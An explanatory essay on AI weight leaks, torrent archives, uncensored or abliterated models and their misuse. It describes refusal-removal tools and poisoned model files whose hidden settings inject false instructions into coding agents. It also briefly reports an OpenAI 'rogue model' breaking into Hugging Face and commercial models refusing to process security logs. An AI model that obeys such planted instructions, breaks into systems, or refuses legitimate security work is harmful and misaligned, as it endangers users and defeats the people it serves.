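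Meta's later ban on training competing models with Llama 2's output is harder to defend. Meta trained on the authors' work without permission, and a developer who trains on Llama 2's output arguably has more right to do so, since probably nobody owns the copyright in most of that output. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies that defend training on the public's work and then forbid others to train on theirs.

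### What the Kadrey ruling decided

The novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta on 7 July 2023 over its use of their books in training, according to Cooley (2023), the law firm that defended Meta. They also argued that LLaMA itself was a "derivative work" of the books, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, which would have given them a claim over the weights. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the derivative-work claim in November 2023 because he saw no way to regard the model as an adaptation of any of the books.

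The case continued over the copying itself. The writers suing Meta alleged that it had downloaded tens of millions of pirated works. Internal messages that became public in February 2025 showed employees talking to the company's lawyers about downloading from pirate libraries. *Meta AI Used 'Astonishing' Load Of Pirated Works, Writers Say* (Konnath, 2025) quotes an engineer who wrote that doing so "from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right".

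Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. US law permits some unauthorised copying as fair use, depending partly on how different the new use is from the original and whether it harms the original's market. Chhabria found Meta's use "highly transformative", so the 13 authors then in the case needed strong evidence of harm to their sales. He thought the most promising argument was that language models could flood the market with competing books. But the authors had offered no meaningful evidence for it, according to the ruling as quoted by Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer.

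This was a narrow victory. *Litigators of the Week* (2025) reports that Chhabria insisted he had not ruled Meta's training lawful, only that these authors "made the wrong arguments". He also left open a distribution claim that Meta, by using torrents, may have helped other people get pirated books.

Two days later, he also dismissed the claim that Meta had illegally removed copyright notices from the books. The law bans such removal only if it helps someone infringe copyright, and he had just ruled that the training copies didn't infringe.

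None of this gave Meta any rights in Llama's weights. A fair-use ruling means the authors can't stop Meta from using their books in this way, but it doesn't make Meta the author of the weights.

### The publishers' suit of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, the publishers Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill, Elsevier and Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and Mark Zuckerberg in New York. They allege that Meta torrented more than 267 terabytes of pirated material to train its Llama models, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Publishers v. Meta Lawsuit*. That is over 1,100 times the combined size of the four leaked LLaMA models. They also allege that Zuckerberg personally approved dropping licence negotiations and using pirated copies instead. Elsevier, which now accuses Meta of using pirate libraries, had earlier sued Alexandra Elbakyan for running one, Sci-Hub.

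Another publisher, Cognella (2026), had filed a separate complaint a day earlier, accusing Meta of having "fed from, and then back into" the market for pirated works. That accusation concerns the distribution question that Chhabria had left open.

The publishers have some advantages over the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*. They know which evidence Chhabria found missing, and a New York court doesn't have to follow his ruling. They can also point to Anthropic's September 2025 settlement with authors, which followed another judge's ruling that training on books could be fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A company can therefore lose over how it got its books even if it was entitled to train on them.

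Marcus Burnside, who wrote Chamberlain Hrdlicka's article, thinks the publishers' claim about copyright notices could be especially powerful. The publishers cite internal messages about deleting lines that contained words such as "ISBN" and "All rights reserved". Burnside points out that a ruling in early 2025 forced Meta to defend a similar claim, but he doesn't mention that Chhabria dismissed that claim in June. If the New York court also finds fair use, the publishers' claim may fail for the same reason.

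Meta won on a related point in a case brought by Austin Beaulier, an artist who makes 3D models. The judge dismissed his claims because putting every file through the same conversion process didn't amount to intentionally removing copyright information. Converting files and training on them internally wasn't distribution either, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The judge allowed Beaulier to file a revised complaint. The publishers' evidence of intent looks stronger, since a filter that searches for the word "Copyright" is designed to remove copyright notices, even if the engineers only wanted cleaner text.

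### The notice to Heretic

Meta was still asserting rights over Llama that month. A company acting for it sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which makes a tool for removing a model's refusals. The project responded by deleting all its altered versions of Llama from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's public statement.

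The statement was partly a joke. The project's leader, who uses the name p-e-w and signed as "Chief Heretic", announced that the project was "recanting" and that AI must remain under the control of "those who have always known what is best for humanity". He also called the circumstances in which Meta developed Llama legally and ethically questionable, and mentioned the lawsuits against the company.

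Techyon doesn't report which rights Meta claimed. Its position may have been stronger than against Presser, because Meta now offered Llama publicly and required anyone who downloaded it from an official source to accept a licence. That licence let people alter the models but restricted harmful uses and set rules for naming altered versions. If the project had accepted those terms, Meta could have relied on contract law without proving that it owned the weights. Someone who later copied an altered model from the project might not have accepted any terms.

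Presser had contested Meta's notice and got his page back. Heretic gave in, which avoided a dispute with a far richer opponent but left the legal question unresolved. The project kept its software online and put a second copy of the code on Codeberg, a hosting service in Germany. It also planned more mirrors and began working on ways to keep its models available even if a hosting company removed them.

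## Leaks, torrent archives and unlocked models after LLaMA, 2023 to 2026

The Heretic project wanted hosts that nobody could pressure into deleting its models, and by late 2026 several other groups were working on the same problem. The new archives use torrents to preserve models that anyone can already download, whereas the 2023 torrent spread a model that Meta was withholding. Leaks of withheld weights have been rare since LLaMA, and most recorded misuse of downloadable models involves models their developers chose to publish.

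### Miqu, a leak the company laughed off

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The page didn't name the developer, but its instructions gave the prompt format used for models from Mistral, a French AI company. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan quoted by VentureBeat, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" and thought it might be the best open model available. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early testers found it at least as good on most tests as Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4.

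Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because the company already released models in a similar way. In December 2023 it had first published Mixtral by posting a magnet link to a torrent, much as a stranger had proposed to Meta on LLaMA's GitHub page. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had helped write the LLaMA paper.

Mistral published Mixtral under a licence that allowed commercial use, but it had not agreed to publish Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. Training finished on the day the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, which Mistral dates to 27 September 2023,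 so Miqu was about four months old when it leaked.

Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't ask the site to take the files down. He could joke about the leak because it showed potential customers how good Mistral's old work was, and the company launched a new model, Mistral Large, four weeks later. A takedown notice would also have had an uncertain legal basis, since Mistral had built the model from Meta's weights and it isn't clear that anyone can own the copyright in weights.

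The watermark improved on Meta's precautions, since LLaMA's weights probably carried no mark. If Mistral marked each customer's copy differently, it could have identified the source of the leak from the weights alone, but Mensch didn't say whether it had. The mark didn't prevent the leak, and other users soon converted the compressed files back to a 16-bit format that was easier to fine-tune. This couldn't restore the precision lost in compression, though Labonne called the result good.

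### Leaks since Miqu

In July 2024 the base version of Llama 3.1 405B appeared as a torrent about a day before Meta published it. As with Stable Diffusion two years earlier, the leak only let people get the model shortly before its public release.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic had offered the model to about 40 organisations so that they could improve their security first. According to Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI-training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was located. They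 got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos and were still using it when Bloomberg published the story, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the group could use Mythos but did not have its weights. They could send it text and read its answers, but they had no file to share, and Anthropic could shut them out by closing the route they had used. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA this way once the model was on 4chan.

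David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, said the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across those organisations probably had access. The same reasoning had applied to LLaMA's approved researchers. He also said that China must already have breached the model too, but he was guessing.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have put the weights of a leading closed model online. Someone could still have stolen a model's weights without releasing them, since a government or a criminal gang would gain more by keeping them secret. But a secret theft wouldn't free a model in the hackers' sense, because it would only add another holder who keeps the weights private.

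### Archives for models that are already public

Most people get open models from Hugging Face. If the uploader or the company removes a model, it is lost unless someone kept a copy. People who disliked depending on one company had a new reason to worry in September 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Hale, 2026, *'The planets aligned'*).

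Pirate Face, whose name combines Hugging Face with the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, turns models on Hugging Face into torrents. It lists each file's official hash so downloaders can check their copies. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises "magnet links that can never be taken down" and counts more than 669,000 models as eligible.

That promise depends on volunteers, called seeders, who keep a complete copy and offer it to others. In September 2026 the site's front page listed nine popular models. Eight had between one and nine seeders, including three with only one. One of those three was a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model, which is a lot for a volunteer to store. An illustration further down the page showed a model with 1,240 seeders. The torrents can also fetch files directly from Hugging Face, so downloads work even when few people are sharing, but that source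 would disappear in the situation the archive is meant for.

LibreAGI, an archive of open models, tries to attract volunteers with a points system. Members earn credit for sharing files, with more for larger models and longer periods, and four times the basic rate for a model with only one live copy left. The site is a private tracker, which coordinates torrents for members only. People join by invitation or by filling in a form with a username, their reasons for joining and the models they would share. This application process is similar to the one Meta used for LLaMA, although LibreAGI's models are also available on Hugging Face without it.

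Park (2026) examined every entry in LibreAGI's public catalogue in a post titled *LibreAGI* on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. On 30 November 2026 the catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes, roughly four times the size of the leaked LLaMA models. People had altered 23 of the entries to stop them refusing requests, and 30 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Every entry matched its original on Hugging Face, and all the originals could still be downloaded there without restriction on 1 December, so LibreAGI hadn't yet saved any model from becoming unavailable.

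LibreAGI's best idea may be its catalogue, which anyone can download and which contains enough information about each torrent for others to rebuild the network if the site closes. That could easily matter, because the site doesn't name its operators and the Internet Archive has no copy of it from before November 2026. Park also found that the catalogue listed four models under the permissive Apache licence, although their original pages gave the base model's licence.

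Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, compares the site to Noah's Ark and thinks it will be useful to historians as well as developers. He mentions two similar archives, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, and expects the collection as a whole to survive even if some sites fail. Some sites probably will fail. LlamaTor, an early project of this kind, began in September 2023, and its programmer last updated the code in January 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Another listing, llama.garden, has a button for reporting torrents with no seeders.

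These archives make it harder for a developer or host to withdraw a published model, but they don't provide models that developers withhold, so they wouldn't have helped someone who wanted LLaMA in February 2023. Pirate Face accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face under the Apache or MIT licence, both of which allow almost any use. Its page shows Llama 4 in a sample command, but Meta's licence would make that model ineligible. LibreAGI accepts the same two licences and one of Alibaba's, and every file must match a public Hugging Face page. Miqu was on Hugging Face but had no licence from Mistral, so it would have been ineligible for both sites.

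### What happened after the warnings about LLaMA

In March 2023, people predicted that the LLaMA leak would cause a flood of scams, spam and disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) doubted this in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They noted the lack of documented malicious use of earlier open models such as GPT-J. They also argued that the cost of writing lies was already very low and isn't a propagandist's main problem, and that spammers struggle less with writing emails than with finding the few people who will fall for them.

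The point about spam was weaker than the one about propaganda. It drew on a paper claiming that Nigerian scammers make their stories implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. Kapoor and Narayanan later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had spent years doing fieldwork on internet use. She pointed out that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. If believable stories help scammers, a model that writes such stories would help them too.

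They also suggested that if reports of malicious use were still missing after a few more months, people should rethink how dangerous such models were. By that test, their scepticism held up well. The two senators who criticised Meta in June cited little beyond automated Tinder conversations, and there is still no well-known case of serious harm from the leaked weights. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised that summer for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly built on GPT-J, a model its developers had released openly two years earlier.

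Some misuse surely went unnoticed, because people who ran LLaMA at home left no record with Meta. Matt Salganik raised this problem with his colleagues Kapoor and Narayanan, noting that wildlife biologists give extra weight to sightings of animals that are hard to spot. They replied that software could recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk, even if it often misjudged a single message. Such software might reveal a large disinformation campaign, but it wouldn't catch someone writing to a single victim.

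The leak also had little time to cause harm that wouldn't have happened anyway, because Falcon was available by June 2023 and Llama 2 in July. A scammer who wanted a capable model after that didn't need the leaked one. The direct harm from the leak therefore depends mostly on what people did with LLaMA in about four months, when it still wrote poor code and got many facts wrong. This is reassuring about LLaMA, but we can infer little from it about a leak of a much stronger model.

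### Unlocked models on Hugging Face

People call models that no longer refuse requests "uncensored", or "abliterated" if someone edited the weights to stop the refusals. Making one used to take an expert, but free tools such as Heretic have made it much easier. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 two years later. Many are probably compressed copies or slight variations of one another, so there must be far fewer distinct models.

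Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code, but don't clearly cover a model that merely no longer refuses requests. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another unlocked GLM-5.3 by the same person, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found models from other uploaders that were still openly advertised for hacking. He asked the company why it had removed only one of the models and got no answer.

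This doesn't seem to follow a consistent principle. An uploader can also easily get around a rule about what a model is "designed" for by deleting a few words from the description and leaving the weights unchanged. Testing what each model can do would be fairer, but a lot of work for a site with more than three million models.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought it was worse to offer finished models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, says the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He objects to a very small group of companies deciding what is acceptable, and told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. Andrew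 Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the scientific basis for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn".

Weidmann's argument is a modern version of the hackers' distrust of authority, and it has some force when a company refuses reasonable requests. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's rogue model, commercial models refused to process the logs because they contained malicious commands, so the security team used GLM-5.2, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. These examples support letting some people use unrestricted models, but they don't settle whether everyone should be able to download one.

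### Recorded misuse of open models

The US government thought open weights could cause more serious problems than the LLaMA leak had. In 2024 NTIA wrote that they could "plausibly exacerbate" risks to public safety, because malicious people could remove the safeguards and build more dangerous systems. That October Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Tech Brew (2024) that evidence of harm had grown over the past few months, especially for voice cloning and other scams. He wasn't sure how well existing defences against fraud would work.

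By 2026 there was more evidence, though much of it was anecdotal. Michigan Public gives several examples:

- Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bomb attack on Trump Tower.
- On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help making scam calls was advised to try Heretic.
- Several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models.

Only the last of these examples describes something people say they finished, and it isn't necessarily harmful. The other two show that dangerous people are interested in unlocked models, but not that anyone used one to carry out an attack or a fraud, or that a search engine would have been less useful. The forum example came from Alice, a company that sells AI security services and so has some reason to stress the threat.

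A clearer case is CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that the network was producing articles with its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. People had feared a similar use of LLaMA, but Meta had published Llama 3 deliberately. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument still applies, since a network that can write more articles doesn't automatically get more readers.

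Image models have probably done more direct harm. In June 2026 Transformer, the publication that ran Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude pictures of a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior politicians. Such a tool targets a particular person, who can be hurt as soon as someone shares the pictures.

The risk has grown fastest in hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that with its safety training removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic competes with open models, so it isn't neutral. The results also come from tests rather than real-world use, and keeping a browser up to date protects against most known flaws. Still, the leaked LLaMA could not write such attacks, so its record is a poor guide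 to the risks of models like GLM-5.3.

Closed models cause harm too. NPR noted that people had used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and make sexual images of children despite the companies' safeguards, and the model that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. But the misuse rates of open and closed models can't be properly compared, because the developer of an open model usually learns nothing about how people use it. For the same reason, a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for ChatGPT.

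### Infected model files

People who download unlocked models can also be victims. In late November 2026 the security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models with traps in them. By 27 November users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and all five were still online.

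All five used llama.cpp's GGUF format, which stores a model's settings alongside its weights. Two of the model files contained a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords, record what the victim typed, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency on the computer. The file's settings made the model begin every answer with a command, and the program started if the user copied and ran that command. The other three models targeted coding agents, which are AI programs that can run commands themselves, by giving them a false instruction to download and run a script from the internet.

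Opening one of these models did not start the hidden program. The figure of more than 2,400 "victims" in malspark's headline is a count of downloads, which may not all have led to infections. The first two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but their uploader did not add the command until 26 November. People who had downloaded them earlier had the hidden program but nothing to set it off. Nobody knows how many people ran the program.

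CipherWatch's *AI Platforms Inherited the npm Trust Model*, an unsigned editorial from May 2026, describes a larger case, unrelated to unlocked models, in which a fake OpenAI page became the most popular on Hugging Face and delivered password-stealing software to an estimated 244,000 users. That is about a hundred times as many as in the November case, though the estimate deserves caution.

In both cases, the attackers exploited people's trust in files from strangers, as others have long done with pirated software. Neither case came from a leak or depended on what a model could do. Leaked weights make this problem worse, because there is usually no official copy to compare them with. LLaMA's downloaders were lucky that Matthew Di Ferrante and Shawn Presser could check the torrent against Meta's files.

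The torrent archives don't solve this. Pirate Face's hashes and LibreAGI's matching rule show that a file matches the one on Hugging Face, so an exact copy of an infected file would pass. LibreAGI's staff review each upload and warn members about some file types that can run code when opened, but the November traps didn't work that way. Hugging Face can delete an infected model once someone reports it. An archive can remove the model from its list, but copies will keep circulating if the archive works as intended.

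## Whether it is right to free a withheld model

The people who run Pirate Face and LibreAGI copy only models that anyone can already download, so they never have to decide whether to override a developer's refusal. The people who spread LLaMA did. None of them wrote out a complete argument for it, but their remarks, together with the older ideas of Levy's hackers and Swartz's manifesto, add up to something like this:

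1. Copying a model's weights takes nothing away from the holder, who still has the model.
2. The holder made the model from the public's writing, so the public has a claim to it.
3. Withholding a powerful model concentrates power.
4. Outsiders who can examine a model make it safer.
5. The model would spread sooner or later anyway.
6. The benefits of freeing it exceed the harms.

If all of this is true, someone who frees a model does nothing wrong. But that conclusion depends mostly on how the benefits compare with the harms. A person could believe Meta had no right to keep LLaMA to itself and still see good reasons not to post it on 4chan.

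### What the holder loses

The leak differed from stealing a bicycle because Meta could still run LLaMA afterward. But copying can wrong someone even when the original stays in place, as when a clerk copies a patient's medical records without permission.

When someone frees a model, its developer loses the power to monitor, correct or recall it, and other people may need the developer to have that power. A defender of leaks can reply that companies also use this power against their own customers. A hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025), whereas people who run a model themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like, which matters to a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment. But nobody knows how to let a developer recall a model when it is dangerous and not when it is merely unprofitable. Anyone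 who frees a model therefore gives up protection against misuse in exchange for protection from the company, and makes that choice for everyone.

### The public's claim

Millions of people wrote the text that LLaMA was trained on, and hardly any of them agreed to let Meta use it. They didn't agree to the leak either. Some would have wanted payment, and others would have wanted their text removed. A leak doesn't pay them, and it makes removal impossible.

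The leaker might answer that nobody could get the consent of millions of people, and that sharing the model with all of them is the nearest substitute. This is a decent reply to a company that claims the model for itself. But if the public as a whole has a claim, one downloader has no more right to exercise it than Meta does. A city's residents own its parks together, but that doesn't entitle any one of them to open a park to traffic. The argument better supports a public decision, such as a law requiring companies to publish old models after some number of years.

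The argument that a model should be free because the public wrote its training text may be getting weaker. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing tests, so more of a 2026 model's ability comes from the company's own computing and less from the public's writing.

### Whether a leak spreads power

The blogger Scott Alexander describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he writes that if AI becomes central to the future, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The worry is more pressing than it was in 2023, because companies now keep some of their best models for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model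 heavily for its own coding and data generation, and had no plans to let outsiders use it. Anthropic's competitors therefore have to work without that model.

A leak may not help with this, because it can benefit the company that withheld the model, as Sernau thought the LLaMA leak had benefited Meta. That alone is a weak objection, because hobbyists also gained, and Meta's gain took nothing from them.

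The bigger difficulty is that having a model's weights doesn't give people the hardware to run it or the means to build the next one. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight H100 chips, costing $200,000, even at 8 bits per weight. A leaked model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits and need 18 such chips, costing about $450,000. Companies that run open models for paying customers would probably refuse stolen weights. The people best placed to use a leaked frontier model would be those with their own computing clusters and little fear of a lawsuit, such as foreign governments.

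*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) adds that outsiders can adjust a model from its weights but can't rebuild it without the training data. It doubts that even a brilliant engineer could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3. LLaMA was small enough that ordinary people could run it once it leaked, which is less true of the models that concentrate power today.

### Outside scrutiny

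Programmers have long argued that open software is safer because more people look for its faults. Nobel and colleagues think this argument partly applies to AI. Anyone with the weights can test a model for bias or dangerous behaviour and publish the results, while outsiders studying a closed model have to rely on the company for much of their information.

They also see limits to freeing a model. When a model overuses "delve", outsiders can guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they can't check. Someone who fixes a fault in open software can send the correction to the project's maintainers, who pass it on to every user, but a leaked model has no maintainers, so the faulty copies stay in use.

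Leaks can also reduce scrutiny, because a company that stops trusting approved researchers may cut off their access. Stella Biderman raised this objection in 2023. Companies still rely on such trust. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would at first give only trusted testers its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company that fears a leak can let testers query a model without giving them the weights, but then the testers can't examine the model's internals.

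Defenders of leaks can fairly point out that a company that chooses its testers can avoid its harshest critics, and that Meta became more open after the LLaMA leak. But researchers can now lawfully study the weights of many models that are only months behind the best, so scrutiny is a reason to free a particular model only if that model has faults the open ones don't share.

### Sooner or later

Independent developers matched the smaller LLaMAs about three months after the leak, so the leaker can argue that the weights, or something equally good, would have reached everyone anyway. This reduces the blame for any harm and the credit for the benefits by the same amount.

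A three-month delay mattered little with LLaMA, which couldn't do anything very dangerous, but it matters much more with a model that can break into computers, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. Alexander's tolerance of open weights depends on such a delay. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and expects that gap to leave time for a warning if open models become dangerous. Leaking the best closed model would remove the delay, so his essay doesn't support such a leak.

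### Benefits, harms and what nobody can undo

Presser guessed that the benefits of releasing models like LLaMA would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. Suppose he was right about the usual results, and the benefits are 10 and the harms 1. A 2% chance of a disaster with a harm of 500 would add an expected harm of 10, turning the net gain of 9 into a net loss of 1. A leaker therefore needs to know how likely the rare outcomes are, which is especially hard to know for a new model. Holding back keeps both options open because a release can't be undone, but in the meantime people go without whatever good the model would have done.

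Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons and campaigned for years for freely shared software and culture, thinks AI should be treated differently. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he said in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, a Llama 3-era interview. He thought the models of the day probably posed little risk, but that nobody knew how to regain control of a dangerous one. He argued that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb, and that people can believe in Linux without having to support making every risk available to the world.

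Comparing a language model to a bomb is too harsh, because a bomb has one use and most people use a language model for ordinary work. Lessig himself said that open models were the only way AI would become accessible in the developing world, and that he might stop worrying if chips had kill switches for dangerous models and users couldn't remove the safeguards. He was talking about weights that companies publish on purpose, but his concern applies more strongly to a leak, because the developer hasn't prepared the model for release.

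Alexander is neutral about open weights, though he doubts they can last. He expects governments to ignore the danger until something goes wrong and then overreact. Criminals using open models to hack companies might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then step in, long before the internet collapsed. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course, because AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. He admits the best objection is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a small attack might not come first as a warning. He would save political effort for the danger of a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was too late to react.

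This is a sensible view of where campaigners should spend their effort, but it doesn't show that any one person is entitled to cause the damage. Alexander is willing to accept some risk to let supporters of open models try to prove him wrong, but he is talking about a public dispute in which governments can still intervene.

### Supporting openness without supporting leaks

In 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Supporters argue that criminals will get capable models whatever the law says, so everyone else needs them for defence. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model after a break-in at the company, which supports this argument. Anthropic didn't sign. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, which doesn't settle what it would do about the others.

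There are other good arguments for openness. Nobel and colleagues point out that small companies can build on an existing model instead of paying to train one. Hospitals and law firms can keep sensitive material on their own computers. Customers don't have to accept new rules that a supplier adopts later.

None of these arguments requires a leak, and a leak weakens some of them. A hospital can't build its records system on stolen weights, and a start-up can't raise money on them. Free-software licences such as the GPL also depend on copyright to make people share their improvements, so a programmer who relies on one has a weak case for saying that other people's licences don't matter. EleutherAI and the OpenLLaMA project acted on the same beliefs without a leak, by training their own models and giving them away.

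Supporters of leaks have a strong answer: lawful openness depends on somebody being willing to fund it. Meta's changes of policy show how quickly that willingness can end. In early 2023 a person without Meta's approval had no model as good as LLaMA to run at home, and the possibility that a nonprofit might eventually build one would have been little help. This answer is weaker now that several companies in different countries publish weights.

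### The unilateralist's curse

When everyone who has a model can decide alone whether to release it, models are released too often, even if everyone wants only to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a company sends a model to 1,000 researchers, and leaking it would do more harm than good. Each of them thinks it over independently and has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to leak it. The chance that all 1,000 hold back is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that someone leaks the model is 63%. In general, if *N* people each have a chance *p* of acting, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ:

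| People with the model | Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% |

The group's average judgement may be excellent, but the most optimistic member makes the decision. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

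They derive *p* by assuming that each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. For *p* to be as low as 0.1%, the true value would have to be about −3.1. A leak can therefore be more likely than not to happen even if it is so harmful that 999 out of 1,000 people would recognise it as a mistake.

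Real researchers read the same news and talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Their mistakes tend to coincide, which makes at least one leak less likely than the formula implies. Still, a person thinking of leaking a model should ask why none of the other researchers has done it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to correct for the unilateralist's curse. People can share what they know before anyone acts, or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but with two people the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, likewise stresses that the curse mainly afflicts people who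 forget how fallible they are.

This advice would have stopped some admirable people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, and most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already stop most people from acting alone, and that Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler were right not to wait for a majority.

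A commenter on that post pointed out that many of Ellsberg's colleagues who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence of what was good for the public. Employees' silence is also poor evidence at an AI company where they own shares. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an imaginary vote might include everyone the decision affects, and Ellsberg might have won such a vote.

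Both sides are more cautious about dangerous technology. The critical post makes an exception for weapons, and several commenters thought that AI-era inventions might leave no chance to recover from a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. The staff argued that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite, and their argument closely resembles the one about concentrated power in AI.

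The unilateralist's curse applies to companies as well as leakers. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, the most optimistic one would decide for the other nine and for the public. The curse is therefore no reason to trust whoever holds the weights.

### Civil disobedience

Swartz's manifesto presented copying journal articles as civil disobedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, most philosophers define this as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law meant to change a law or policy. People who do it accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general.

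The LLaMA leakers met these conditions to different degrees. Presser acted openly, gave his reasons and used a legal procedure to contest Meta's takedown notice. Contesting the notice is compatible with accepting the law, since many philosophers think a protester may plead not guilty. llamanon posted under a pseudonym and has never come forward. Some philosophers would excuse the secrecy if the person took responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. Most would also excuse the lack of advance warning, because Meta would have closed the link.

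Accepting the penalty is a lot to ask when the penalty is extreme. Delmas (2026), in *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*, argues that people may sometimes evade punishment if they face grossly disproportionate charges. The thirteen felony charges against Swartz show that this is a realistic concern for someone who copies files.

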